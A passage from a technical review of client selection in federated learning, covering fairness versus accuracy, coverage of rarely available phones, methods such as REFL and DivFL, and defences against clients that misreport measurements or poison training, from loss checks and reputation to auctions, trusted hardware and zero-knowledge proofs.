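Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025), in *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, asked whether fairness is worth a loss of accuracy. They simulated 50 clients, 20 of which trained in each of 50 rounds. In one setting, each client kept its own processor and connection speeds throughout, while in the other, the simulation drew new speeds for every client in every round.

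They compared random and greedy selection with two rules that combine speed and past turns. RBFF divides a client's speed score by one plus its earlier turns, while RBCSF subtracts a penalty for each earlier turn. Despite its name, this version of RBCSF has no virtual queue and no guaranteed rate. The table shows results on handwritten characters, with only two kinds of character per client. Fairness here is the ordinary Jain's index, and time is for all 50 rounds:

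| Selection | Accuracy, fixed speeds | Hours | Fairness | Accuracy, changing speeds | Hours | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.6% | 7.1 | 0.973 | 38.2% | 7.3 | 0.969 |
| RBFF | 35.0% | 6.7 | 0.873 | 38.6% | 6.4 | 0.994 |
| RBCSF | 29.9% | 7.4 | 0.726 | 37.9% | 6.2 | 0.989 |
| Fastest connections | 28.6% | 5.8 | 0.400 | 36.9% | 6.4 | 0.964 |
| Fastest processors | 29.7% | 4.9 | 0.400 | 36.3% | 5.3 | 0.973 |

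With fixed speeds, always choosing the fastest processors cut training time by 31% compared with random selection. It also chose the same 20 clients every time, which is why the index is exactly 0.4. When speeds changed, the same rule cut training time by 27%, and clients got almost equal turns because different ones were fastest in each round. Real phones fall somewhere between the two settings because their processors are stable but their connections change.

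Zaland and colleagues' accuracy results only loosely support their conclusion that fairness and good performance can go together. On CIFAR-10 photos with fixed speeds and two categories per client, choosing the clients with the fastest connections gave 24.4% accuracy and choosing those with the fastest processors gave 16.2%, although both methods had a fairness index of 0.4. Accuracy evidently depended more on which clients the server kept using than on how unequal the turns were.

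### Should every client get equal turns?

One argument for equal turns is that they bring more varied data into the model. In *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026) tested this with 100 clients, 10 of which had examples from only a few categories. Including those clients gave significantly higher accuracy than excluding them, although training took more rounds.

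Equal turns may also keep clients in the system. Shi and colleagues point out that clients the server never selects can't earn rewards, so they may leave. Zaland and colleagues add that repeated selection drains batteries and wears out devices, which could drive away frequently selected clients too.

The accuracy argument for equal turns fails when the neglected clients have bad data. When Tsai and colleagues gave 80% of clients systematically wrong labels, random selection could do much worse than leaving those clients out. The server would need to distinguish clients with wrong labels from clients with rare categories, but the team's quality score, which is based on testing each client's model, can't do this.

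Shi and colleagues also argue that strictly equal turns can be unfair to clients that contribute more, because others share the benefits while adding little. This argument is persuasive when clients are paid for their turns, but weaker for a phone keyboard, where a client with little useful data still has a user who needs the model to work.

Clients' availability limits how equally any selection rule can distribute turns. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) uses records of 1,000 phones, 213 of which were available less than 5% of the time. If each round uses 10% of clients, equal turns would require every phone to train in 10% of rounds, which those 213 can't do.

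To judge fairness, Behfar and Mortier divide each client's total benefit from training by the share of time it was available. Their selection rule favours clients that are rarely available. In a test with 100 clients, it reached an average accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 60.1% for q-FFL, which gives no extra turns to clients that are often offline.

Giving clients equal turns per opportunity is different from giving them equal turns in total. Suppose one phone is available in 100 of 1,000 rounds and another in 500. If each has the same 10% chance of being chosen whenever it is available, they get about 10 and 50 turns. Giving both 30 turns makes the totals equal, but the first phone then trains in 30% of the rounds it could join and the second in 6%.

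## Clients whose data the model misses

Leaving out a client does little harm to the model if other clients hold similar data. Coverage is the share of the population's data that reaches the model, and it can be high even when turns are very unequal. Suppose 100 clients hold ten kinds of data, with ten clients for each kind. A server that always picks the same ten clients, one of each kind, scores only 0.1 on Jain's index, yet the model is trained on every kind. A server that gives 99 clients equal turns and never picks the last one scores 0.99, but if that client has the only examples of some category, the model gets no training on that category.

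The server can't inspect clients' data, so researchers often measure coverage by counting how many different clients have contributed. A client whose update arrives too late to be used doesn't add to coverage, even though it did the training.

### When fast clients are enough

In *REFL*, Abdelmoniem, Sahu and colleagues (2023) compared random selection with Oort, which prefers fast clients with high losses. They trained a model with each method for 1,000 rounds on Google Speech, a dataset of recordings of 35 spoken words, with every client always available. They ran this comparison twice, changing only how the recordings were divided among the clients.

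The first test used the division of data among clients from the benchmark suite *FedScale*, and Oort was clearly better because its rounds were shorter. Abdelmoniem and colleagues found that this division is close to IID, since most of the words appear on more than 40% of the clients. A few fast clients together therefore hold recordings of nearly every word.

In the second test, each client had only about a tenth of the words. Random selection now reached higher accuracy and brought in more distinct clients, and the extra training time was tolerable.

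The simulation assigned hardware at random, so slow clients were no more likely than fast ones to have particular words. Even 100 clients with four random words each would almost certainly cover all 35. Oort's model therefore probably lacked varied recordings of each word rather than whole words. The loss could be larger if slow clients held kinds of data that fast ones lack.

### Clients that are rarely available

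Much of what is known about phones' availability comes from *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020). Yang, Wang and colleagues used a keyboard app to record when 136,000 phones were charging, idle and on wi-fi during one week. The app's users live mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America.

Abdelmoniem and colleagues analysed these records and found that half of the users were available for at most 5 minutes and 70% for at most 10. Their graph shows that these figures are for single periods of availability, not the week's total. A round that lasts longer than a few minutes will therefore lose many phones before they finish.

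Abdelmoniem and colleagues then repeated the Google Speech tests with these availability records. Accuracy hardly changed when clients held similar data, but it fell by about 10 percentage points when each client had only a few of the words.

Yang and colleagues simulated how availability affects which phones take part under random selection. The server drew 100 of the available phones each round. By the time the model reached its target accuracy, after 6 to 24 hours, about 30% of the phones had never taken part. The most active 30% had done 81% of the computation, compared with 54% when every phone was identical and always available.

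Limited availability reduced accuracy more than differences in hardware did. On text from the keyboard app, realistic availability lowered accuracy by 9.5% and realistic hardware differences by 0.4%. On handwriting, the figures were 1.1% and 0.1%. These are relative losses. The keyboard model predicted fewer than 10% of words correctly even under ideal conditions, so its absolute loss was below one percentage point.

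q-FFL, which gives clients with high losses more influence, couldn't make up for the missing phones. On the keyboard text, it reduced the variance in accuracy by 10.5% under ideal conditions but by only 3.7% under realistic ones. A client that never trains has no update for the server to give more weight.

### Heavy users and over-selection

Huba and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. They compared ordinary rounds with rounds that used 30% over-selection and with asynchronous training.

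The slowest phones often had the most examples, so over-selection tended to discard the updates of people who typed a lot. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better, after a million client updates:

| Training | All phones | Phones at the 99th percentile of data volume | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds without over-selection | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 |
| Rounds with over-selection | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 |
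| Asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 |

Over-selection made training seven times as fast, but raised perplexity by 53% for the heavy users and by 7% overall. Without over-selection, the model predicted heavy users' words much better than other people's, an advantage that disappeared when over-selection was used. The model trained with over-selection looks fairer if fairness means equal accuracy, but it is worse for both groups, so equal accuracy doesn't prove good coverage.

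The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the opposite problem, in which federated learning may give heavy users too much weight because they have more examples. Over-selection can reverse this by discarding heavy users' updates before the server averages them.

Asynchronous training included the slow phones without losing time. The phones that contributed had almost the same distribution of examples as those in rounds without over-selection. Asynchronous training's low perplexity is due partly to this better coverage and partly to the server's ability to update the model more often. Huba and colleagues attribute about half of its speed advantage over over-selection to these more frequent updates.

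### Do slow phones belong to particular groups of people?

Researchers often suggest that leaving out slow phones means leaving out poorer people. *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning* (2020) links network speed to socioeconomic status and suggests that the times people charge their phones could reflect day and night shifts. Hard and colleagues write more cautiously that hardware and connection speed may correlate with socioeconomic factors. They give the example of a speech model that makes more errors on some dialects.

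Hard and colleagues built a similar link into their simulation instead of measuring one. Of 3,400 clients with handwriting data, they made 800 slow and removed the digits 0 to 4 from the others' data. This test can show what happens if slow clients hold unique data, but not whether they do.

Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*. They analysed two weeks of movement data from 53,253 phones in a European capital and sorted the 178 phone models into three tiers by age, price and processor benchmark. A typical low-tier model cost about a sixth as much as a high-tier one and had a quarter of its computing score.

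According to the fitted distributions, people with high-tier phones moved over an area about 36% wider on average than people with low-tier phones did. They also divided their time among more varied places, with an average variety score of 1.74, compared with 1.44 for the low tier. The standard deviation within each tier was 1.05, so a phone's tier is a poor guide to one person's movements, but leaving out a whole tier would still change the overall mix of data.

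Excluding low-tier phones would also leave out many people. These phones made up 22% of the sample in the capital and 41% in a nationwide catalogue from 2022. When Zanella and colleagues balanced the tiers while selecting clients, their measure of fairness improved by up to 34% with no loss of accuracy.

These results show that owners of cheap, old phones can have different data, at least for predicting where people go next. They don't show that the same phones are the stragglers in real training, because the tiers are based partly on benchmark scores and not on measured completion times. In the tests by Huba and colleagues, a phone was often slow because its owner had many examples, and owners of expensive phones could have many examples too.

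Yang and colleagues also found little sign that rarely available people write differently enough to affect overall accuracy. Most of their tests matched availability records with data at random, but for the keyboard text they could also match each person's record with that person's own text. This made little difference compared with the total effect of realistic conditions. The check measured average accuracy, so accuracy could still have been lower for a small group.

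None of these studies measured how fast phones trained and compared that speed with their owners' income or dialect. It is plausible that slow clients come mainly from disadvantaged groups, but this remains an assumption.

### Choosing clients that will soon be unavailable

REFL, the method of Abdelmoniem and colleagues, tries to improve coverage by giving priority to clients that may not be available later. The server first estimates how long a round takes:

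new estimate = 0.75 × length of the last round + 0.25 × old estimate

If the last round took 100 seconds and the old estimate was 140, the new estimate is 110. The server then asks each client that checks in for the probability that it will be available between 110 and 220 seconds from now, roughly when the next round will run. Clients estimate this from their charging history.

The server picks the clients with the lowest probabilities and breaks ties at random. If three clients report 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the round has two places, the last two train. The first can probably train in a later round. If all clients are always available, they all report the same probability, so the server picks at random.

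After taking part, a client sits out several rounds (five in the experiments). Without this pause, the same rarely available clients could take many of the places whenever they were online.

### Accepting late updates

REFL also keeps updates that arrive after their round has ended. An on-time update has a weight of 1, and a late one has this weight:

weight = 0.65 / (rounds late + 1) + 0.35 × (1 − e^(−d / d_max))

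Here d is the squared distance between the late update and the average of the on-time updates, and d_max is the largest such distance among the late updates in that round. The first part shrinks as the delay grows. The second part gives more weight to unusual updates, which may come from data that the on-time clients lack.

| Late update | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 round late, a tenth of the largest distance | 0.36 |
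| 1 round late, the largest distance | 0.55 |
| 4 rounds late, the largest distance | 0.35 |

An unusual update that is four rounds late therefore counts about as much as a fairly ordinary one that is one round late. The distances are relative, so if only one late update arrives, it has the largest distance and gets the full bonus of 0.22, however ordinary it is. The server must also see each late update separately to calculate its distance. Secure aggregation would normally prevent this, though Abdelmoniem and colleagues say REFL can work with it.

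The REFL paper also proves that, under certain conditions, training with late updates converges at the same long-run rate as training without delays. The proof assumes that each client's gradient equals, on average, the gradient for the whole population. Non-IID data violate that assumption, so the support for REFL in those cases comes from experiments.

Hard and colleagues point out that reduced weights still leave some bias against slow clients. If ten on-time updates each have a weight of 1 and three late ones each have a weight of 0.5, the late clients supply 23% of the updates but account for only 13% of the total weight.

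Hard and colleagues propose another way to use late updates, called FARe-DUST. The server updates the model as soon as the fast clients reply, and later adds the slow clients' updates to a stored record of that round. It uses these records to build additional "teacher" models. New participants train on their own examples and a teacher's predictions, so the slow clients' data influences the main model indirectly. In tests on images, handwriting and text, FARe-DUST and a related method were more accurate on slow clients' data than existing methods.

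### What REFL gains

Abdelmoniem and colleagues judged REFL mainly by its accuracy and the total time clients spent on training and communication. Unlike time-to-accuracy, this total includes work that the server throws away. REFL reached better accuracy than existing methods with as little as half the client time.

On Google Speech, when each client had data for only a few words, REFL reached significantly higher accuracy than Oort in less time. Both parts of the method contributed. Giving priority to rarely available clients helped even when the server discarded late updates. Accepting late updates improved results even when all clients were always available, especially with non-IID data.

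The REFL paper also compares REFL with SAFA, which has every available client train and ends the round once a set share have replied. SAFA covers many clients, but in one test it wasted about 80% of their computing time. When each client had data for only a few words, REFL was 10 percentage points more accurate than SAFA and used about 60% less client time.

REFL has an optional setting that saves more work by inviting fewer new participants when the server expects late updates from earlier ones. The setting slowed training in a test with 50 participants per round, where REFL reached 42% accuracy after 15 hours with it and 48% without it. Without the setting, REFL used about 55% more client time over the same period.

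The simulated phones had realistic availability, but the experiments assumed that 90% of their availability forecasts were correct. To support this figure, Abdelmoniem and colleagues trained forecasting models on records from 137 phones, and the predictions closely matched later charging. Each of these phones had at least 1,000 recorded samples, so forecasts for new clients could be much worse.

Charging is also easier to predict than availability. Yang and colleagues found that loss of power caused 37% of interruptions to training, while people using their phones caused 46% and network changes 18%. The server also has to trust each client's forecast. Abdelmoniem and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could keep reporting low availability to get selected, and they rely on the five-round pause to limit how often this works.

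*MDA* (Eslami Abyane, Drew and Hemmati, 2022) takes the opposite approach, favouring clients that are reliably available. The server uses its own records of each client's availability and failures to finish, rather than forecasts. Leaving failures aside, a client that was recently available 80% of the time is four times as likely to be chosen as one that was available 20% of the time.

This made training up to 6.5% faster than random selection and reduced the number of rounds that timed out by up to 38%. The approach makes sense when rarely available clients hold much the same data as others. If their data differ, training is faster but the model learns less from those clients, so REFL's priority is the better choice.

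### Choosing clients with different updates

A server can also pursue coverage directly by choosing clients whose gradients together represent everyone's. Balakrishnan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Client Selection for Federated Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, DivFL. It looks for the group of participants with the lowest value of:

total distance = sum over all clients of the distance to the nearest participant's gradient

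Checking every possible group would take too long, so the server adds one client at a time, always the one that reduces the total most. Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients have gradients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The server first picks the client at 3, which gives the lowest total, 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 11. It then picks the client at 10, which lowers the total to 4, whereas adding the client at 2 would lower it only to 9. A rule that chose the largest gradients would pick the clients at 10 and 4.

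The client at 3 stands for four clients and the one at 10 only for itself, so a weighted average would be (4 × 3 + 10) / 5 = 4.4, close to the true average of 4. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead give participants equal weights, which gives 6.5 here. They report that equal weights worked well in their tests, but in this example the rare client gets half the weight although it is only one of five clients. Their analysis also includes an error term that further training doesn't remove, and its size depends on how well the participants' gradients represent those of all clients.

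They tested DivFL on handwritten letters with 500 clients, each holding two of ten letters:

| Selection | Accuracy, 10 participants | Accuracy, 20 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 78.7% |
| Power-of-Choice | 67% | 89.7% |
| DivFL | 86% | 86% |

DivFL's advantage was greatest when few clients trained, because a small random group is more likely to miss some letters. With 20 participants, Power-of-Choice, which favours clients with high losses, did slightly better than DivFL. DivFL's lead over Power-of-Choice with 10 participants is less certain than it appears in the table, since the paper describes it as marginal in the main text and reports the larger gap in the appendix.

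The follow-up method in *Submodular Maximization Approaches for Equitable Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) adds each client's loss to the calculation, so that selection considers both how much clients differ and how poorly the model performs on their data.

DivFL also needs gradients from every client, including those it doesn't select. To reduce uploads, the server can collect these gradients only once every ten rounds, which made little difference on the handwriting data. With 500 clients and 10 participants per round, the server then receives 500 gradients for every 100 training updates, so selection takes five times as many uploads as training. The requirement is even harder to meet on phones, because most are offline at any moment and the server can't collect their gradients.

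## Clients that misreport their measurements

A client may misreport its measurements to be selected for training, either to poison the model or to earn more rewards. How much it can gain by lying depends on which measurements the server can check.

### What the server sees for itself

The server times each reply, so a client can't just claim to be fast, but it can look slower by waiting before it replies. Lai and colleagues mention this as a way for clients to hide their exact speed. Oort doesn't penalize the delay as long as the reply arrives within the target time.

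A client can skip work to look faster. In Nishio and Yonetani's simulation, the slowest clients needed 500 seconds to make five training passes over 1,000 images. A client that made only one pass would finish in 100 seconds. The server has only the total time, so this client would look the same as one with a faster processor.

The training loss, the number of examples and the mix of labels are harder to check, because the server has no true value to compare them with. A client that reports a loss of 2.3 may be misreporting it, or may be accurately reporting the loss on data that comes from a rare category or has wrong labels.

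A client that overstates its number of examples can raise both its statistical utility in Oort, which grows in proportion to that number, and its weight in federated averaging. In the earlier example of averaging, three phones held 600, 300 and 100 sentences, and the averaged parameter was 0.30. If the third phone claims 1,000 sentences, its weight rises from 10% to 53%, and the average moves to 0.44, closer to that phone's own value of 0.6.

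Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies*, choose clients by their mix of labels. Each round starts with 10 random clients out of 100, and the server adds up to five more to bring the combined mix closer to a target, such as equal numbers of every label. Each remaining client calculates how far the mix would be from the target if it joined, and the server adds the one that reports the smallest distance.

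This raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.78 on handwritten digits spread very unevenly across the clients. But a client that always reported a distance of zero could join every round, while the average client joins at most 15% of them. The server would have trouble noticing because secure aggregation hides each client's label counts from it. Huang (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, calls self-reported contribution scores easy to implement but "fragile to dishonest parties".

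### Authentic, correctly computed and based on real data

A trustworthy report has three separate properties:

- It is authentic. It comes from the client it names, and nobody has changed it on the way.
- The client computed it correctly, by running the prescribed calculation on its stored examples.
- The data behind it are real. The examples record what actually happened, and their labels are right.

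In AdRo-FL, a method that filters clients and then randomly chooses among those left, clients digitally sign their scores. The signature confirms who sent a score, but a client can still sign a false one.

A report can also come from a genuine phone and app that compute the loss correctly, but on planted data. For example, someone could type thousands of invented sentences into a keyboard app.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied attackers who changed the labels of examples on their own devices but left the training software alone. A check of the device, the app or the calculation would have found nothing wrong.

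### How far Oort limits a liar

Lai and colleagues recognised that a client might deliberately report an arbitrarily high loss. Oort has three defences against this, which also protect it from clients with bad data:

- It caps each client's utility, for example at the 95th percentile of all clients' values.
- It stops choosing a client that has taken part more than 10 times.
- It draws participants at random from the high scorers, so a top score doesn't guarantee a place.

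The cap stops one extreme value from dominating the ranking, but a client that misreports can still score as high as the top 5% of clients. If more than 5% of clients report inflated values, the cap itself becomes an inflated value.

Random sampling mostly delays the selection of a client that misreports its measurements. If 400 clients with similar scores qualify for 80 places, each has a one-in-five chance of being selected per round. A misreporting client among them would need about 50 rounds to be selected 10 times, and 50 rounds is a small part of a long training run.

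The limit on turns is therefore the strongest of the three defences. Suppose training lasts 500 rounds and each round selects 100 of the 14,477 clients in the OpenImage dataset. Random selection gives each client about 3.5 turns on average (500 × 100 / 14,477). A client that lies and reaches Oort's limit of about 10 turns gets roughly three times as many.

A single client that misreports its measurements can gain far more in a larger population. Under random selection, the 1.66 million clients in the Reddit dataset get an average of 0.03 turns each, so a client that gets 10 turns by misreporting has more than 300 times the average.

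Clients that misreport gain less as a group, because Oort has to try a client before it can rank it by loss. With 100 places per round, Oort tries about 12,000 clients in 500 rounds. If 1% of these misreport and each gets 10 turns, they fill 1,200 of the 50,000 places, or 2.4% instead of 1%. Their share could be higher if they pose as fast clients, which Oort tries first, or if an attacker creates new identities whenever the old ones reach the limit on turns.

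The limit also excludes honest clients after 10 turns, even one that has the only examples of a rare category.

In Lai and colleagues' test with randomly changed labels, the affected clients reported their true losses, so the test doesn't show how well these defences work against false reports. A client that lies strategically could report a value just high enough to be selected, and one that poisons its data could consistently mislabel one category instead of changing labels at random.

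### What extra turns are worth to an attacker

Tolpegin and colleagues measured how the harm attackers do depends on when and how often they take part. They spread the data evenly across 50 clients and trained image classifiers for 200 rounds, with 5 clients taking part in each round. Attackers relabelled one category as another, such as dogs as cats, so that the finished model would make the same mistake.

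Overall accuracy barely reflected the damage. When 40% of clients were attackers, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its accuracy across all ten categories fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

Timing mattered a great deal. If the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered and usually ended up as good as one without an attack. If they took part only after that, the outcome depended heavily on the last few rounds. The table shows the share of the targeted category that the final model recognised:

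| Targeted category | No attacker in the last round | At least one attacker in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 82.5% | 73.9% |
| Cars | 89.4% | 77.3% |
| Dogs | 73.1% | 57.5% |
| Trousers | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Coats | 89.6% | 51.5% |
| Shirts | 73.2% | 49.8% |

If 5 of 50 clients are attackers, random selection has a 42% chance of including at least one of them in the last round. If misreporting their measurements raised the attackers' share of places from 10% to 30%, that chance would exceed 80%. Oort limits how often a client takes part but not when, so it offers little protection against an attack near the end of training.

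Tolpegin and colleagues also simulated attackers that were available much more often than honest clients. After round 75, each place had a 60% to 90% chance of going to an attacker. When at least 10% of clients were attackers, recognition of the targeted category fell by more than 20%, and it fell most at the highest availability. With fewer attackers, greater availability made little difference because there weren't enough of them to fill the places.

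These results are from 2020 and involve very small rounds. One attacker among 5 participants supplies 20% of the average, compared with 1% in a round of 100. The results show why an attacker benefits from extra turns, but not how much damage to expect in a population of millions.

### Forged channel readings in AirTrojan

Many poisoning studies avoid client selection by having attackers take part in every round. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) uses full participation by default and also tests random selection.

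Lyu and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited*, examined how much misreporting matters when clients share a wireless network and the server prefers those with good radio channels. Attackers can forge the channel readings the server uses, even though channel quality is a physical property and may seem safer to rely on than a reported loss. Their attack, AirTrojan, forges these readings either to get an accomplice into the round or to keep an honest client out.

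One study combined forged channel readings with three kinds of model poisoning and tested the attacks against seven defences on three datasets. One stealthy kind of poisoning worked well when the attacker was guaranteed a place in training. Its success rate fell below 10% when clients were selected by channel quality, because the attacker was rarely chosen. Forging the readings raised the success rate back to about the level it had with a guaranteed place.

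Informed selection therefore worked as a defence in this case, but only by accident and only while the measurements were accurate. The server should treat any measurement that a client can influence as self-reported, even if the server's own equipment records it.

### Comparing a client's losses over time

One inexpensive check is to compare each reported loss with the client's previous one. Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, calculate:

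relative change = |new loss − previous loss| / previous loss

The server flags a client if its loss jumps, or if its loss is still high but hardly changes. A flagged client can still take part, but the server gives its updates less weight over the next few rounds. In a test on handwritten digits with five clients and one more that misreported its measurements, accuracy after 20 rounds was 84% with the check and 41% without it.

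Plain federated averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so a false report alone couldn't have lowered accuracy to 41%. Either the misreporting client also sent harmful updates, or something else differed between the runs.

A client that multiplies all its reported losses by the same factor would also pass the check. If its loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9, the relative change is 0.1. If it reports 2.0 and 1.8 instead, the relative change is still 0.1, but Oort would score the client as twice as useful. The check also needs reports from successive rounds, but the average client in the OpenImage example would train only three or four times in 500 rounds. Bhaskar and colleagues leave colluding clients and secure aggregation to future work.

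Checking updates as well as losses works better. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests a method called FedLAW against 80 attackers among 200 clients. FedLAW gives more weight to clients that report low losses, so the attackers reported losses that were too low, but it also penalises updates that point away from the combined update. The attackers' weight fell to zero by about round 22 when they reported an average loss and by about round 28 when they reported a lower one, a difference of only about six rounds.

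### Testing each model on the server

The server can avoid relying on reports if it has trustworthy examples of its own. VARS-FL uses such a set to decide who should train in later rounds. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, use one to decide which of the returned models to keep:

1. The server measures the loss of every returned model on its own examples and sorts the models from lowest to highest.
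2. It starts with the best model and averages in the next best.
3. It continues for as long as each addition lowers the loss of the average, then discards the remaining models.

The test used 10 clients over 50 rounds. Attackers either mislabelled their data or added random noise to their updates from round 10. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos after the attack began, with five attackers. Multi-Krum is a defence that keeps the updates most similar to one another.

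| Data and attack | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | FedGreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly uneven data, no attack | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Mildly uneven data, wrong labels | 30.9% | 22.7% | 61.6% |
| Mildly uneven data, noise | 10.8% | 11.0% | 61.6% |
| Very uneven data, no attack | 50.1% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Very uneven data, wrong labels | 25.8% | 20.7% | 37.6% |
| Very uneven data, noise | 10.6% | 16.2% | 10.1% |

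FedGreed kept nearly all of the model's accuracy when the clients' data were mildly uneven. With very uneven data and noisy updates, its accuracy dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest client whose data cover only a few categories can return a model that does as badly on the server's examples as a noisy one, so the server can't tell them apart.

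Huang found a related problem with the Shapley value, which measures how much a client's update contributes to the combined model. The Shapley value underestimated the contribution of clients that hold nearly all the examples of some category. Server-side tests can therefore treat some of the most valuable clients unfairly, even when they remove the need for self-reported scores.

Testing models on the server's examples limits the harm from planted data only where those examples reveal it, and doesn't secure any of the three properties of a report. With 10 participants, the server runs through its examples up to 19 times per round: once for each model and up to nine times for the averages. Like other filters applied after training, FedGreed doesn't shorten the round or work with secure aggregation.

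### Reputation when updates are hidden

A server that sees only the sum of the updates can still judge the round as a whole. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, build a reputation system called FPP on this idea. In their main experiments, nine candidates test the current model on their own data and report their losses. The server compares the average with that of the last model it approved:

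- If the average loss has risen by more than 25%, the server restores the earlier model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the last round by 0.85.
- Otherwise, it keeps the new model and multiplies their reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.

Clients with better reputations are more likely to become candidates, and the six candidates with the highest losses then train. Honest clients lose reputation when they share a round with an attacker, but one good round offsets one bad one.

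With 11 honest clients and one attacker that sent noise or reversed its updates, FPP reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as without an attack. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while the honest clients' reputations stayed at 0.85 or above.

However, FPP relies on losses that a dishonest client can falsify. Suppose the last approved model had an average loss of 1.0 and eight honest candidates report 1.0 for the new one. If a ninth, dishonest candidate reports 3.3, the average rises to 1.26, and the server discards a good model and penalises the clients that trained it. Several dishonest candidates could also report low losses to hide real damage to the model. Assumpcao and Villas tested attackers that sent harmful updates, but none that reported false losses.

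A targeted attack might also pass the 25% threshold unnoticed. In tests by Tolpegin and colleagues, the model could stop recognising dogs while its overall accuracy fell by only four percentage points.

Reputation also takes time to build up. In the run with 12 clients, the one attacker took part often enough for its record to become clear. With 3.5 turns per client, an attacker that spoiled every round it joined would still have a reputation of 0.52 to 0.61. Assumpcao and Villas also ran FPP with 345 clients, but all were honest.

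*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes another attack, in which clients send good updates early in training so that the server keeps choosing them after they start sending harmful ones. The paper's selection rule therefore gives a client a high chance of selection only if it has a good record both over all its turns and over its last 10. But under Oort a client gets no more than 10 turns in total, so the two records would be the same.

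Reputation doesn't secure any of the three properties either. It only makes repeated harm less likely, and an attacker can escape a bad reputation if it can rejoin under a new name, so a reputation system needs separate proof of identity.

### Paying clients for honest reports

A truthful auction sets payments so that no client can earn more by misstating its costs. Suppose a server has one place to fill, and three clients ask for 2, 3 and 5 cents. The client that asks for 2 cents wins and is paid 3 cents, the lowest losing price. If it asked for more than its true cost, it wouldn't be paid more and could lose the place.

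An auction can encourage clients to report their costs honestly because they bear those costs themselves. Data quality is harder, since the server would have to tie the payment to something it can check, such as how much the model improves on the server's own examples. An auction also can't deter a poisoner that values damaging the model more than being paid, since it could ask for no payment and win every time.

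Németh and colleagues list 11 incentive schemes for federated learning, not all of them auctions, and find that evaluations of the schemes lack quantitative comparisons with leading methods on standard datasets, so their relative benefits and drawbacks are unclear. Auctions are compatible with secure aggregation as long as payments don't depend on individual updates. Auctions weaken one motive for lying, but they don't verify that a report is authentic, correctly computed or based on real data.

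### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area that runs a program without interference from the device's owner and signs the result. If the loss calculation runs there, the server can check that the report is authentic and that the approved program produced it. The attestation in Google's 2019 system checked only the device and the app. This approach also works with secure aggregation, because the program can mask the update before it leaves the protected area.

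The protected program still has to accept whatever examples the device gives it, so it can't detect invented sentences. Requiring it also excludes clients without suitable hardware. If these are mostly cheap or old phones, this security requirement excludes the same people that a preference for speed may already exclude.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince the server that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stresses the advantage that these proofs don't need special hardware. How useful a proof is depends on which statement the client proves.

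In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), clients prove that their loss is below a limit. For a small image model, creating a proof took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, checking it took about 0.3 seconds, and the proof added less than a kilobyte to the client's message. For a simpler model that recognises physical activities, both steps took about 0.1 seconds.

These times are short because the proof covers only the comparison between the loss and the limit. Commey and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover the calculation of the loss. A client could therefore make up a low loss value and correctly prove that it is below the limit.

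Wang and colleagues' own method, Veri-CS-FL, requires clients to prove their selection scores. The server trains a reference model on a small clean dataset. Each client trains its own model, calculates how similar it is to the reference model, and sends the server a proof of that similarity along with a hash, a short code that identifies the client's model. Only the clients with the highest scores upload their models, and the server checks each model against its hash.

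In a test with 20 clients whose images had different amounts of noise, using only the four best models gave over 90% accuracy and did better than using four chosen at random. A proof is 128 bytes and takes milliseconds to check.

Creating the proof is the slowest step, and it takes longer for larger models. Wang and colleagues measured the time for models with up to 4,096 parameters, on a server with 64 gigabytes of memory. Google's 2019 keyboard model had about 1.4 million parameters, more than 300 times as many, and phones would have had to create the proofs.

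Veri-CS-FL also assumes that every client trained honestly. Its proof shows that the client calculated the similarity correctly for a particular model, but not how the client produced that model. The server has to see the selected models to check their hashes, so the method as described doesn't work with secure aggregation.

A fuller approach is for clients to prove the training itself. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a client commits to its dataset, so that it can't change the data later without detection, and then proves that it trained the model on that dataset. This stops a client from skipping work or reporting a loss that belongs to different data. In principle, the approach could also work with secure aggregation if the proof covered the masked update. Wang and colleagues don't report the overhead of such proofs, but the proofs would have to cover many more calculations than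 a proof of a similarity score does.

Even a complete proof of training can't establish that the data are real. A client can commit to wrongly labelled photos, train on them exactly as instructed and prove that its loss is high. If the server favours clients with high losses, the proof would help this client be selected.

| Remedy | Property it secures | Measured cost | Works with secure aggregation |
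|---|---|---|---|
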